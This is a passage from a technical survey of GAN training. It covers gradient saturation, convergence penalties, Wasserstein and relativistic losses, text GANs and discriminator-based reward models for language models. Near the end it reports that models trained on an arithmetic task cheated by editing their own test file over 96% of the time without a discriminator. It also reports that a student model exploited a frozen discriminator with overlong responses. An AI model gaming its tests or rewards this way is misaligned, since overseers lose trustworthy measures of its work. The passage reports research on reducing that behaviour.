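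In the two-point example, a slope limit of 1 holds the logits at 1 and −1. The minimax gradient then has magnitude 0.27 and the non-saturating gradient 0.73, however long the discriminator trains. But a slope limit prevents saturation only when the data are close together on the scale the limit sets, as the earlier example of points ten units apart showed.

### A GAN that circles its target

The methods so far are meant to keep the generator's gradient from vanishing. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* uses its one-point example to study a different failure, in which the gradient is strongest when it should be zero.

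All the real data lie at 0, the generator produces a single point θ, and the logit is wx. With the minimax loss and infinitely small steps, the two parameters change at the rates

dθ/dt = w × sigmoid(wθ) and dw/dt = −θ × sigmoid(wθ)

Multiplying the left equation by θ and the right one by w, then adding them, gives zero, so θ² + w² never changes. Suppose the generator starts at θ = 1 with a flat discriminator, w = 0. The logit begins to slope downwards to the right, which moves the generator left. When θ reaches 0, w is −1, the steepest slope in the cycle, so the generator moves past the data. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the process repeats on the other side.

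With ordinary simultaneous steps, the parameters spiral outwards at any learning rate, as in the xy game. Training with the non-saturating loss converges when the steps are infinitely small, but extremely slowly. The linear logit doesn't cause these problems, because the best score it can reach still equals the JSD up to constants.

A Wasserstein GAN has the same problem. The slope of its optimal critic changes sign with θ, so it would have to jump from one value to the other as the generator crosses zero. The paper proves that with a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of critic steps per generator step, a Wasserstein GAN generally doesn't converge in this example. The version with a gradient penalty doesn't either, because the penalty pushes the critic toward a slope of 1 even when the generator matches the data. Keeping the critic exactly optimal would avoid the problem, but nobody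 does this in practice.

The paper's solution is to penalise any slope at all. The R1 penalty is

γ/2 × average over real data of ‖∇a‖²

and R2 is the same with generated data. In the one-point example, either penalty adds −γw to the rate of change of w, which damps the cycle as friction damps a pendulum. With γ = 0.1, each loop brings the parameters to about 53% of their previous distance from the balance point. With γ = 1 the circling disappears. With γ = 10 there is no circling either, but part of the error takes about 28 units of time to halve, twice as long as with γ = 0.1. Input noise has a similar damping effect, so it can help even when vanishing gradients are not the problem.

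The paper extends the result to general GANs whose data may lie on thin surfaces. Without a penalty, nothing in the objective removes a discriminator slope that points away from such a surface, even if the generator is perfect. With R1 or R2, training converges if it starts close enough to the balance point, the learning rate is small, the generator can reproduce the data exactly, and the discriminator can detect any departure from it. The theorem does not cover training that starts far from the balance point.

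The experiments support it only moderately. One comparison used four two-dimensional datasets with six architectures, and took each method's best result from a search over optimisers, learning rates and penalty strengths. R1 and R2 did slightly better than unpenalised training and the penalised Wasserstein GAN. The difference was larger on images. Unpenalised GANs quickly collapsed when trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on 1024 × 1024 faces, while R1 kept training stable.

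### What R1 does to saturation

R1 has no weight that fades when the discriminator is confident, so it can stop the logits from growing. In the two-point example, the discriminator now has a best finite slope w, which satisfies 2 × sigmoid(−w) = γw. Solving this for several values of γ gives:

| Penalty strength γ | Best slope w | D at the generated point | Size of minimax gradient | Size of non-saturating gradient |
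|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.91 | 0.020 | 0.077 | 3.84 |
| 0.1 | 2.13 | 0.106 | 0.226 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.337 | 0.228 | 0.447 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.476 | 0.045 | 0.050 |

Without the penalty, the minimax gradient would go to zero as the discriminator trained. A moderate penalty keeps it at about 0.23, but a strong one makes it weak again because the logit is nearly flat. The non-saturating gradient doesn't vanish here even without the penalty, and adding the penalty only makes it smaller.

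A penalty on slopes can also prevent flat regions if it covers the space between the distributions. Because the penalty squares the slope, a short, steep drop is penalized more than a long, gentle one of the same height. In an earlier example, the logit dropped from 25 to −25 between x = 4 and x = 6 and was flat around the generated data at 10. Its squared slope adds up to 25² × 2 = 1,250. Spreading the same drop evenly from 0 to 10 reduces the total to 5² × 10 = 250 and leaves a slope at the generated data.

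*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) makes a related case for a penalty that pulls the discriminator's gradients towards zero. It argues that a discriminator with the original loss concentrates on regions where fake samples are close to real ones, and that a generator can't discover real data where the gradient vanishes. The penalty encourages gradients of similar size across regions of the data.

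R1 doesn't guarantee this outside special cases such as the straight-line logit, because it penalizes the slope only at real data. A flexible discriminator can be flat at every training image, incur no penalty, and still have a slope of any size around the generated images.

### Two hundred random architectures

The best-known evidence for the Wasserstein side is a test of robustness by Gulrajani and colleagues. They started from DCGAN and drew 200 variants at random, with 4, 8, 12 or 20 layers in each network, different activation functions and widths, and normalisation switched on or off. They trained each variant on 32 × 32 ImageNet images for 100,000 generator steps, once with the standard GAN objective and once as a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty. A run counted as a success if its Inception Score exceeded a threshold:

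| Inception Score above | Only standard GAN | Only penalised Wasserstein GAN | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 88 | 110 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 147 | 42 | 11 |
| 7 | 1 | 104 | 5 | 90 |
| 8 | 1 | 34 | 0 | 165 |

With the threshold for success set at a score of 5, the penalised Wasserstein GAN succeeded with 189 architectures and the standard GAN with 42. For comparison, the researchers' ordinary DCGAN scored 7.24. They cautioned that they had chosen the architectures to show conditions in which their method works, and that these aren't representative of useful architectures.

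The difference is too large to dismiss, but the test can't isolate its cause, because the two methods used different losses and Adam optimiser settings, and only one had a penalty. Also, where a discriminator had batch normalisation, the Wasserstein critic had layer normalisation, which treats each image separately. The standard GAN's settings came from DCGAN, so they may have been a poor fit for the more unusual variants.

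A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to separating the effect of the loss from that of the constraint on the discriminator. Gulrajani and colleagues trained a DCGAN and six altered architectures, one with 101 layers, on bedroom photographs, using the gradient penalty, weight clipping, the DCGAN method and the least-squares GAN. Only the gradient penalty trained every architecture with one set of hyperparameters. Weight clipping used the same Wasserstein loss, so that loss alone wasn't sufficient. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, the penalty also beat clipping when both used the same optimiser and learning rate.

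The penalised Wasserstein GAN was more robust, but Gulrajani and colleagues reported that its sample quality was comparable to the standard objective's for equivalent architectures. On CIFAR-10, DCGAN reached its score in fewer hours of computation, though the penalised Wasserstein GAN's score was steadier at the end. Robustness improved images by making it possible to train better networks. A residual network, in which each block adds a correction to its input, reached an Inception Score of 7.86, compared with 6.16 for a published DCGAN.

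### The same penalty on the original loss

Gulrajani and colleagues suggested trying the missing combination, the original GAN loss with the new penalty. Fedus and colleagues did so on the synthetic lines described earlier and on three image datasets (coloured digits, CIFAR-10 and faces). They added the penalty to the non-saturating GAN and also tested the DRAGAN penalty, which applies to the discriminator's slope near real data instead of between real and generated samples.

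All the models used the DCGAN architecture, and each was trained with 27 combinations of learning rates and noise dimensions. The non-saturating GANs made one discriminator update per generator update, while the Wasserstein GAN made five. Fedus and colleagues compared the models by their Inception Score on CIFAR-10, by how much their generated faces differed from one another, and with a separately trained Wasserstein critic.

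Both penalties made the non-saturating GAN less sensitive to its settings and tended to improve its best results. The penalised non-saturating GANs performed about as well as the penalised Wasserstein GAN, with a fifth of the discriminator updates. When the Wasserstein GAN was cut to one discriminator update per generator update, its samples got worse on all three datasets. These results are the best evidence from this period that the penalties help without the Wasserstein loss.

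The losses still gave different results. On faces, the Wasserstein GAN failed at some settings and produced images that did not look like faces, while the non-saturating GANs usually produced images that were less varied than real photographs. Each penalised non-saturating version still collapsed on one dataset. The Wasserstein GAN scored better with the separate critic on digits and CIFAR-10, but this result is hard to interpret because that critic may be biased towards generators trained on a similar objective.

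All these models used batch normalisation, which Gulrajani and colleagues had removed from their critic because it conflicts with the penalty. This may have put the Wasserstein GAN at a disadvantage in the comparison.

Larger comparisons with equal tuning budgets also favoured the original non-saturating loss. In 2017, Mario Lucic's team found no evidence that any alternative it tested consistently beat the non-saturating GAN. In 2018, Karol Kurach's team recommended the non-saturating loss with spectral normalisation as the default.

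### R3GAN: a new loss and two penalties

A more recent experiment varied the loss and the penalty separately. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, built an image GAN called R3GAN from a relativistic loss and both zero-centred penalties, R1 and R2. *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) introduced relativistic losses, which depend on the difference between the scores of a real and a generated sample. In the version that R3GAN uses, the discriminator raises and the generator lowers

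average of log sigmoid(a(x) − a(g(z)))

The relativistic loss is motivated by mode collapse rather than saturation. An ordinary discriminator can separate all the real images from all the fakes with one boundary, so the generator can succeed by moving every sample just across it, perhaps to the same place. With the relativistic loss, a generated sample has to score well relative to each real sample it is paired with. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that this loss has no local minima at which the generator misses modes, whereas the ordinary loss has exponentially many such minima.

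Pairing the scores does not remove output saturation. If the real sample's logit is 10 higher than the generated one's, the slope of this loss with respect to the generated logit is −0.000045, the same as for the ordinary minimax loss at a logit of −10. As before, a non-saturating version avoids this small slope. In it, the generator minimises −log sigmoid(a(g(z)) − a(x)). *The relativistic discriminator* gives a general form for such versions.

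The relativistic loss does not guarantee convergence either. Huang and colleagues proved that without a penalty it can fail to converge when the data concentrate near a single point, much as in the one-point example. They also proved that it converges locally with R1 or R2.

They then trained a small residual network on the stacked-digit images described earlier, which have 1,000 possible combinations. They counted how many the generator produced and estimated KL(generated‖real) over the combinations:

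| Loss and penalty | Combinations found | KL(generated‖real) |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Ordinary GAN, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic, R1 only | Diverged | Diverged |
| Ordinary GAN, R1 only | Diverged | Diverged |

In this test the penalty determined whether the GAN trained at all, and the loss determined how much of the data's variety it learned. Varying the strength of R1 from 0.1 to 100 did not stop the relativistic version from failing. When training failed, the discriminator's gradient at the generated samples exploded rather than vanished.

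Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the gap in R1 described above. Early in training the real and generated images are far apart, so a powerful discriminator can keep a penalty on real images low without changing its behaviour near the generated ones. They cite earlier work linking such explosions to discriminators that memorise the real images. With both penalties, the average squared gradient was about the same on real and generated data, even early in training.

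R1 alone doesn't always fail. StyleGAN2, the face generator from the limited-data experiments, uses it with the non-saturating loss. Huang and colleagues started from that model and removed almost all its special features, and the remaining network still trained stably on 256 × 256 faces. They then added their own components one at a time, with similar network sizes and the same amount of training:

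| Model | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features | 12.46 |
| With the relativistic loss, R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| With a residual architecture | 9.95 |
| With further architectural changes (R3GAN) | 7.05 |

The new loss and penalties lowered FID by 0.81, and the new architecture lowered it by another 4.60. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the architectural changes possible. This resembles Gulrajani and colleagues' experience with residual networks, but the table doesn't test the claim because it omits the new architecture with the old loss.

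With full training, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on these faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On 64 × 64 ImageNet, it scored 2.09 using one network evaluation, while the diffusion model EDM scored 2.23 using 79. Huang and colleagues did not test it on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

*Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) uses the recipe as a baseline for predicting an agent's future states rather than images. The baseline GAN has the relativistic loss and both penalties, and the penalty coefficient falls from 0.05 to 0.005 during training.

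### Adversarial signals for few-step diffusion models

By 2026, much work on fast image generation started from diffusion and flow models, which turn noise into an image over tens of network evaluations. Distillation trains a model to do the same in one or a few evaluations. Training it to imitate the slow model's outputs is relatively easy, but images generated in a single step often lack fine texture. An adversarial loss can restore that texture, because a discriminator can penalise blurred images.

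Liu and colleagues' reasons for avoiding the discriminator include unstable training, slow convergence and the memory it needs. They also say it causes vanishing gradients, but as discussed earlier, that objection relies on the formula for an optimal discriminator, so it isn't evidence that the discriminators in current distillation methods saturate.

The alternative, APEX, obtains a similar signal from the generator itself. The network receives a text prompt as a list of numbers, and APEX creates a second, "shifted" version of that list, for example by reversing its signs. The network learns to model its own current outputs under the shifted prompt. Comparing its predictions under the two prompts gives a correction, which is a difference of scores with a constant weight. The method therefore has no sigmoid that could saturate and doesn't require tuning a penalty.

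Liu and colleagues used APEX to adapt Qwen-Image, a text-to-image model with 20 billion parameters, in six hours. The adapted model scored 0.89 in one step on GenEval, which tests how well images match their prompts. The original scored 0.87 in 50 steps. This shows that a model can learn from a GAN-like gradient without a discriminator, but not how much of the gain came from the constant weight.

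Distribution matching distillation (DMD) also uses a difference of scores. As *Few-Step Streaming Video Generation via Condition Shifting* describes it, a frozen copy of the original model supplies the score of the reference distribution, and a separate network learns the score of the generator's current outputs. Both scores are for images with added noise. The noise gives the two distributions positive density everywhere, as instance noise did in 2016, so their scores exist even if the clean images lie on separate surfaces. The difference estimates the gradient of the reverse KL divergence, which gives every sample the same weight.

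DMD avoids a saturated output, but its second network still has to keep up with a changing generator, as a discriminator does. The video version of APEX removes that network. In a matched comparison with DMD, removing it reduced peak memory per processor from 102.7 to 98.2 GiB and the time per training step from 35.9 to 32.6 seconds. In 70 paired videos, human raters preferred the APEX model to a DMD-trained model for following instructions (22 wins, 1 loss and 47 ties), but preferred the DMD-trained model's motion.

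Some recent methods keep the discriminator, including the least-squares method in *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*. The results discussed earlier showed that this method needed a better-trained discriminator rather than a weaker one.

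## Text GANs: discrete outputs and saturated rewards

The discriminator's gradient indicates how to improve a sample by changing it a little. An image can be changed this way because a pixel can become slightly brighter. Text consists of tokens, which are characters, words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between them, so "cat" can't become slightly more like "dog". *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that this guidance makes little sense for text, because the vocabulary probably has no token that corresponds to such a small change.

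Text generators usually end in a softmax, which turns one score per token into probabilities that add up to 1. A GAN can pass these probabilities directly to the discriminator, so that gradients still flow back through the discriminator to the generator. Alternatively, it can sample a token from the probabilities and train the generator by reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's output as the reward. An overconfident discriminator causes different problems in the two designs.

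### Probabilities in place of characters

Gulrajani and colleagues used the softmax design for a small language model that generated 32 characters at a time. A convolutional generator turned a noise vector into 32 lists of probabilities, one per position, and a convolutional critic took those lists directly as input. The real sentences came from the Google Billion Word dataset, a large news corpus, with each character encoded as a one-hot vector that had a 1 for that character and a 0 for every other. To print a generated sentence, they took the most probable character at each position.

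This design gives the discriminator a shortcut. With a vocabulary of three characters, a real character might be (1, 0, 0) and a generated one (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The sum of the squared entries is 1 for every one-hot vector but 0.815 for the generated vector. A discriminator that computes only this sum can separate real from generated text without learning anything about language. Its logit still gives the generator a gradient, but that gradient raises whichever entry is already the largest. If the generator wrongly gives "x" a probability of 0.9 after "q", the gradient pushes that probability higher.

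Gulrajani and colleagues use the JSD to explain the difficulty. Real text is encoded as one-hot vectors, while the generator's outputs can spread continuously over all lists of probabilities. The KL divergences between two such distributions are infinite, "and so the JS divergence is saturated". They add that GANs do not literally minimise these divergences, but in practice a discriminator might quickly learn to reject everything that isn't one-hot and then give meaningless gradients.

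The conclusion about the JSD is right, but it doesn't follow from the infinite KL divergences. In the earlier three-point example, both KL divergences are infinite but the JSD is only 0.347. Here the JSD is log 2 because a softmax never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so no generated vector equals a real one.

The Wasserstein-1 distance does shrink in this setting as the generator's output approaches real text. Suppose the correct character is always the second of the three, (0, 1, 0). If the generator's output moves from (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), the distance falls from 1.31 to 0.12, while the JSD stays at log 2. Gulrajani and colleagues argue that the Lipschitz constraint forces the critic to slope steadily from the generated vectors towards real text.

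Their model made frequent spelling errors, probably because it had to choose each character independently, but it learned quite a lot about the statistics of English. They could not get comparable results with the standard GAN objective, though they do not claim it is impossible. They say it is unclear whether their approach would work beyond a toy model. The comparison doesn't show whether the Wasserstein loss or the gradient penalty made the difference.

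### Sampled tokens and rewards

SeqGAN was the best-known early model to use the sampling design. Its generator, a recurrent network, picks one token at a time at random according to its own probabilities. When the sentence y is complete, the discriminator's output D(y) becomes the reward. The generator then follows a policy gradient, which raises the probability of sentences in proportion to their reward:

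gradient of the average reward = average of D(y) × ∇ log G(y)

where G(y) is the probability that the generator gives to the sentence and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the generator's parameters. To judge an unfinished sentence, SeqGAN completes it several times at random and averages the rewards.

The logit gradient ∇ₓa, which carried the signal in image GANs, does not appear in this formula. The generator uses only the discriminator's output, so the discriminator's slope between sentences doesn't matter. But the rewards must differ between sentences. If every sentence gets the same reward, the average gradient is zero, because the sentence probabilities must add up to 1 and the generator can't raise all of them at once.

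Suppose the generator produces sentence A with probability s = sigmoid(θ) and sentence B otherwise. The gradient of its average reward with respect to θ is then s(1 − s) × (reward of A − reward of B). The table shows this gradient at s = 0.5 for the raw rewards, their logarithms, and standardised rewards, which are computed by subtracting the pair's mean and dividing by the pair's standard deviation.

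| Reward of B | Reward of A | Gradient, raw | Gradient, logarithms | Gradient, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.173 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.000025 | 0.173 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000101 | 0.00000025 | 0.0025 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewards of 0.0001 and 0.0002 are nearly equal in absolute terms, so the raw gradient almost vanishes. Taking logarithms preserves the twofold difference in how likely the two samples are to be real, just as the non-saturating loss does for images. Standardising the rewards also restores the scale, but it turns even a 1% difference into a full-strength update, and a difference that small may be an accident of the discriminator's training. Neither method helps if the rewards are exactly equal.

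Noise in the gradient is a separate problem. With the logarithms of 0.0001 and 0.0002 as rewards, −9.21 and −8.52, a single draw of A contributes −4.26 to the gradient and a single draw of B contributes +4.61. These average to the true gradient, 0.173, but each is off by about 4.4. Averaging about 650 draws reduces the random error to the size of the gradient itself. Subtracting the mean reward removes this noise in the two-sentence case, because either draw then contributes 0.173. With the raw rewards, about nine draws are enough, so the gradient is tiny but relatively less noisy. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, can partly make up for a small gradient if all the rewards shrink together.

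Mode collapse can happen even when the rewards are neither small nor noisy. If A's reward is 0.6 and B's is 0.5, the gradient favours A at every value of s, and training continues until the generator produces only A. For any fixed discriminator, a generator gets the highest average reward by always repeating the top-scoring sentence, so only a change in the discriminator can stop the collapse.

### Text distributions that barely overlap

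A softmax language model that samples its tokens gives every possible sentence some probability, however small. The supports of real and generated text are therefore never strictly disjoint, and the JSD is always below log 2.

In practice the difference can be negligible. Suppose all the real data are one sentence, which the generator produces with probability ε = sigmoid(θ). At ε = one in a million, the JSD is 0.0000074 below log 2, by direct calculation. Its slope with respect to ε is −6.9, so moving probability onto the real sentence would lower it quickly. But its slope with respect to θ is only −0.0000069, because a softmax changes small probabilities by small amounts. A batch of 64 sentences would also almost never include the real one, so a good discriminator would give every sentence in the batch a reward close to zero. Rescaling those rewards can't provide information about a sentence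 the generator hasn't sampled.

This is one reason to start from a generator that already writes plausible text. SeqGAN first trained its generator by maximum likelihood, the standard method for language models.

On a finite set of sentences, the Wasserstein distance also loses one of its theoretical advantages. Let TV be the total variation distance, which is the smallest share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Each unit of probability travels at least the shortest distance between two sentences and at most the longest, so

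shortest distance × TV ≤ W₁ ≤ longest distance × TV

W₁ therefore goes to zero exactly when TV and the JSD do. For the parallel lines, however, W₁ shrinks to zero while the JSD stays at log 2.

W₁ can still fall when generated text gets closer to real text without matching it. Suppose the only real sentence is "the cat sat", and distance is the number of characters that differ. If a generator moves nearly all its probability from a string with all 11 characters wrong to "the cat sit", W₁ falls from about 11 to about 1, while the JSD stays close to log 2.

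### Diagnoses and remedies from 2017 and 2018

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information*, gave the clearest description of reward saturation. They reported that SeqGAN's gradient vanishes severely when the discriminator is much stronger than the generator, because the rewards become too small to change the parameters. Their model, LeakGAN, replaces each reward with a function of its rank in a batch of B sentences:

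new reward = sigmoid(12 × (0.5 − rank / B))

If four sentences have rewards of 0.0004, 0.0003, 0.0002 and 0.0001, their new rewards are 0.953, 0.5, 0.047 and 0.0025. The mean and variance of the new rewards are the same in every batch. But ranking discards the sizes of the differences, so the four sentences would get the same new rewards if the best one had started with 0.9, or if all four had differed only by noise.

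LeakGAN also passes the discriminator's internal features to the generator as it generates each sentence. This addresses another weakness, since a single reward at the end of a long sentence doesn't show which words were good. Because LeakGAN combined several changes, its better scores don't show how much the rescaling contributed.

*Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduced RankGAN, which replaces the classifier with a ranker. The ranker measures the cosine similarity between a sentence's features and those of a human-written reference, then compares the sentence with others by multiplying their similarities by a constant γ and applying a softmax. Lin and colleagues say that ranking can relieve the vanishing gradient, and the formula supports this if γ is small. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the reward with one competing sentence can't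 fall below 0.119 when γ = 1, but it can fall to two billionths when γ = 10.

Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Feature Matching for Text Generation*, attributed vanishing gradients to the JSD being constant when distributions have no shared support. Their TextGAN replaces discrete words with an approximation that gradients can pass through. Its generator minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the discriminator's features for real and generated sentences, instead of trying to fool the classifier. They warned that the gradient can still vanish if the kernel is much narrower than the typical distance between data points, as the logit's slope did in the earlier two-point example with a narrow kernel.

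Zhang and colleagues also note that the batch size needed for a reliable comparison grows with the number of features, so they tried compressing the features or matching only their means and covariances. They treat mode collapse as a separate problem. In their view, the log D loss encourages it, and discrete text presumably makes it worse because neighbouring noise vectors can produce the same sentence.

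*Adversarial Text Generation via Feature-Mover's Distance* (2018) observes that most text GANs combine the standard GAN objective with policy gradients, and cites Arjovsky and Bottou's result to explain why their training signal is weak. That result is about gradients that pass through the discriminator, and policy gradients don't pass through it. A near-perfect discriminator can still weaken the signal in these GANs, but only by giving generated samples nearly equal rewards.

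SeqGAN's experiments suggest that a weak discriminator was at least as harmful as a strong one. When the generator took many steps between discriminator updates, it improved quickly at first, but the undertrained discriminator gradually gave it misleading feedback. Training was stable when the generator took one step at a time and the discriminator trained for longer. Giving the discriminator several fresh sets of generated sentences helped further.

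### Tests against likelihood training

Early papers on text GANs reported better results than maximum likelihood, mostly on a synthetic test that Yu and colleagues designed. In this test, a recurrent network with random weights, called the oracle, produces 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens that serve as the real data. Each generator trains on them and then writes new sequences. Its score is the average negative log-likelihood of those new sequences under the oracle, so lower is better. SeqGAN scored 8.74, and a model trained with maximum likelihood scored 9.04. Yu and colleagues also asked 70 experts whether Chinese poems were written by humans or machines. The experts accepted as human 54% of SeqGAN's poems, 42% of the maximum likelihood model's and 60% of the real ones.

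The oracle score ignores diversity, so a generator that repeats one likely sequence gets an excellent score. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) showed how much this matters by changing the temperature of a likelihood-trained model. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the model makes safer and more repetitive choices without retraining.

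| Model | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

A fair comparison has to measure quality and diversity together, so Caccia and colleagues sampled from each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. They built their own GAN with the main improvements from earlier papers and searched 300 combinations of settings. The likelihood model used the same code without adversarial training, and a sixth as many trials. It gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than the GANs on every metric they studied. They also found that most official GAN implementations were prone to extreme mode collapse.

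One motivation for text GANs was exposure bias. A likelihood-trained model learns to continue real text, but when it generates text it must continue its own output, including its mistakes. Caccia and colleagues concluded that this mismatch was less harmful than the complications of training a GAN on discrete sequences. *Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey, likewise reports that adversarial training hurts performance. The problems it identifies are instability, extreme sensitivity to initialisation and settings, and an error signal that may be too weak for the model to learn fluent language.

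*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) came closest to matching models trained by maximum likelihood. Its model, ScratchGAN, used no likelihood pre-training and relied on large batches, a reward for every token instead of one per sentence, and a regularised discriminator. Large batches reduce noise in the gradient, and frequent rewards help identify which tokens were good, so a large part of the method addresses problems other than saturation. ScratchGAN scored slightly better than the likelihood model across temperatures on a version of FID for sentences, but the likelihood model's samples appeared more diverse on another pair of metrics. The paper concludes that ScratchGAN gives up some local consistency for slightly better global consistency.

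None of these comparisons measured how much saturated rewards contributed to the GANs' poor results. The collapse that Caccia and colleagues saw could happen even with well-scaled rewards, and ScratchGAN changed several things at once. The weak results are therefore poor evidence for the JSD explanation, even though papers of the time often cited that explanation.

### Large language models with a learned discriminator

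Discriminators returned in 2025 as reward models for large language models. These generators start out fluent, so they no longer have to learn to write from scratch using the discriminator's feedback. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a discriminator for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, provided text but not probabilities. Generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the paper's method, trains the discriminator to score the teacher's response to a prompt above the student's, and trains the student to raise its own score.

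The discriminator is a copy of the student with an added output for an unbounded score. It minimises −log sigmoid(teacher's score − student's score), the same kind of paired loss as in R3GAN. The student's reward is the score itself, so no sigmoid flattens it. The student trains with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt, here eight, and standardises their rewards within the group, so even small differences in score produce full-sized updates. But GRPO's signal vanishes if the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, as *A Brief Overview* (2026) notes, because their rewards are then identical.

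On a test in which GPT-4o rated responses to real user prompts, a student with 14 billion parameters scored 52.1 and its teacher 51.7. Chi and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method:

| Student | Change | Score on user prompts | Average on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | None | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| | No warm-up for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| | No warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |
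| | Discriminator twice as large | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| | Cross-entropy loss for the discriminator | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| | Discriminator more than twice as large | 47.8 | 46.9 |

During the one-epoch warm-up, the student imitates the teacher's responses and the discriminator learns to tell the two apart. Chi and colleagues think that without the student's warm-up, the discriminator separates teacher from student too easily. Ordinary output saturation can't be the problem, since the reward is unbounded and standardised. A more likely cause is that the differences between student and teacher don't help much in identifying the best of the student's eight responses.

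Freezing the discriminator was worse. After about 300 steps, the student had learned to exploit it with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while GAD remained stable for thousands of steps. A fixed discriminator can give large, clearly different rewards and still lead the student in the wrong direction.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what the discriminator's score means. If every response has positive probability under both models, the optimal score is

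log(teacher's probability / student's probability) + a constant for each prompt

GRPO subtracts each group's mean, which cancels the constant, so only the differences between scores within a group matter. Apart from the constant, the student's average reward is −KL(student‖teacher), the negative of the reverse KL. GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation, so its match to the reverse KL is inexact. In a toy experiment by Chi and colleagues, the student concentrated on a few of the teacher's modes instead of covering them all, as one would expect from the reverse KL.

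The student changes after every update, so the optimal score changes too. Ma and colleagues steadied the discriminator by filling half of each batch with recent comparisons from a pool of 4,096, while the student still trained only on fresh responses. In their example, the teacher produces two kinds of response with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, while the student currently produces them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. If the pooled responses are split evenly between the two kinds, the gap between the optimal scores shrinks from 2.77 to 2.01. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that standardising would cancel this change in a group with only two distinct scores, so the pool can help only when responses are more varied.

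Their method beat GAD in all 24 combinations of two students, three judges and four sets of prompts, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points. The 24 results share prompts and judges, so they are not independent. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh responses fell below 50% six times with GAD and once with the pool. At those moments the discriminator was far from perfect and had fallen behind the student, as in SeqGAN's unstable runs.

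*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats an undertrained discriminator as the main danger. It gives the discriminator several updates per generator update, keeps old examples in replay buffers, and clips each token's reward to a fixed range. Clipping prevents extreme updates, but it can make the reward flat again. If the range is −5 to 5, logits of −12 and −15 both become −5.

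In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) returned to SeqGAN's form of reward, the discriminator's probability D, which in their case is the probability that a human demonstrator wrote the answer. Their method, VARL, trains models on tasks with a checkable answer, such as fixing a bug so that a program passes its tests. The reward is D if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. They rejected the logit as a reward because it can be negative, which would give some correct answers a lower reward than incorrect ones. D is always positive and never exceeds 1.

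They show that with an optimal discriminator, the average of D over generated samples is ½ − ¼Δ, where Δ is the integral of (p − q)²/(p + q). This is the same divergence that appeared in the analysis of least-squares GANs, and as with those GANs, the generator's update is not the gradient of Δ. Direct calculation shows that the update with D as a fixed reward matches the gradient of KL(p‖p_mix), one of the two halves of the JSD. The same applies to SeqGAN.

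This reward can saturate, and VARL doesn't rescale it. Damani and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, so rewards of 0.0001 and 0.0002 would differ by only 0.0001 in the update. Instead, they kept the discriminator from becoming too strong by updating it only when its accuracy on the latest generated batch was below 80%. Accuracy is an imperfect guide to saturation, since a discriminator can classify every sample correctly with unsaturated outputs such as 0.49 and 0.51. They also trained it only on correct answers, so that it couldn't identify generated answers by their errors, and mixed old samples with new ones.

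They also controlled the discriminator's input. When they gave it whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. When they gave it summaries of plot, style and tone, training was steadier and the generated stories won more often against human ones. Length, much like one-hot vectors for the 32-character model, let the discriminator separate the two sources without learning what makes the text good.

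VARL raised bug-fixing accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as human ones. It was also tested on an arithmetic task where the model could cheat by editing its own test file. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and cheating fell to about 1%, compared with over 96% for models trained without the discriminator. Cheating increased briefly around step 30. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as machine-made and lowered the reward for it. They say careful engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.
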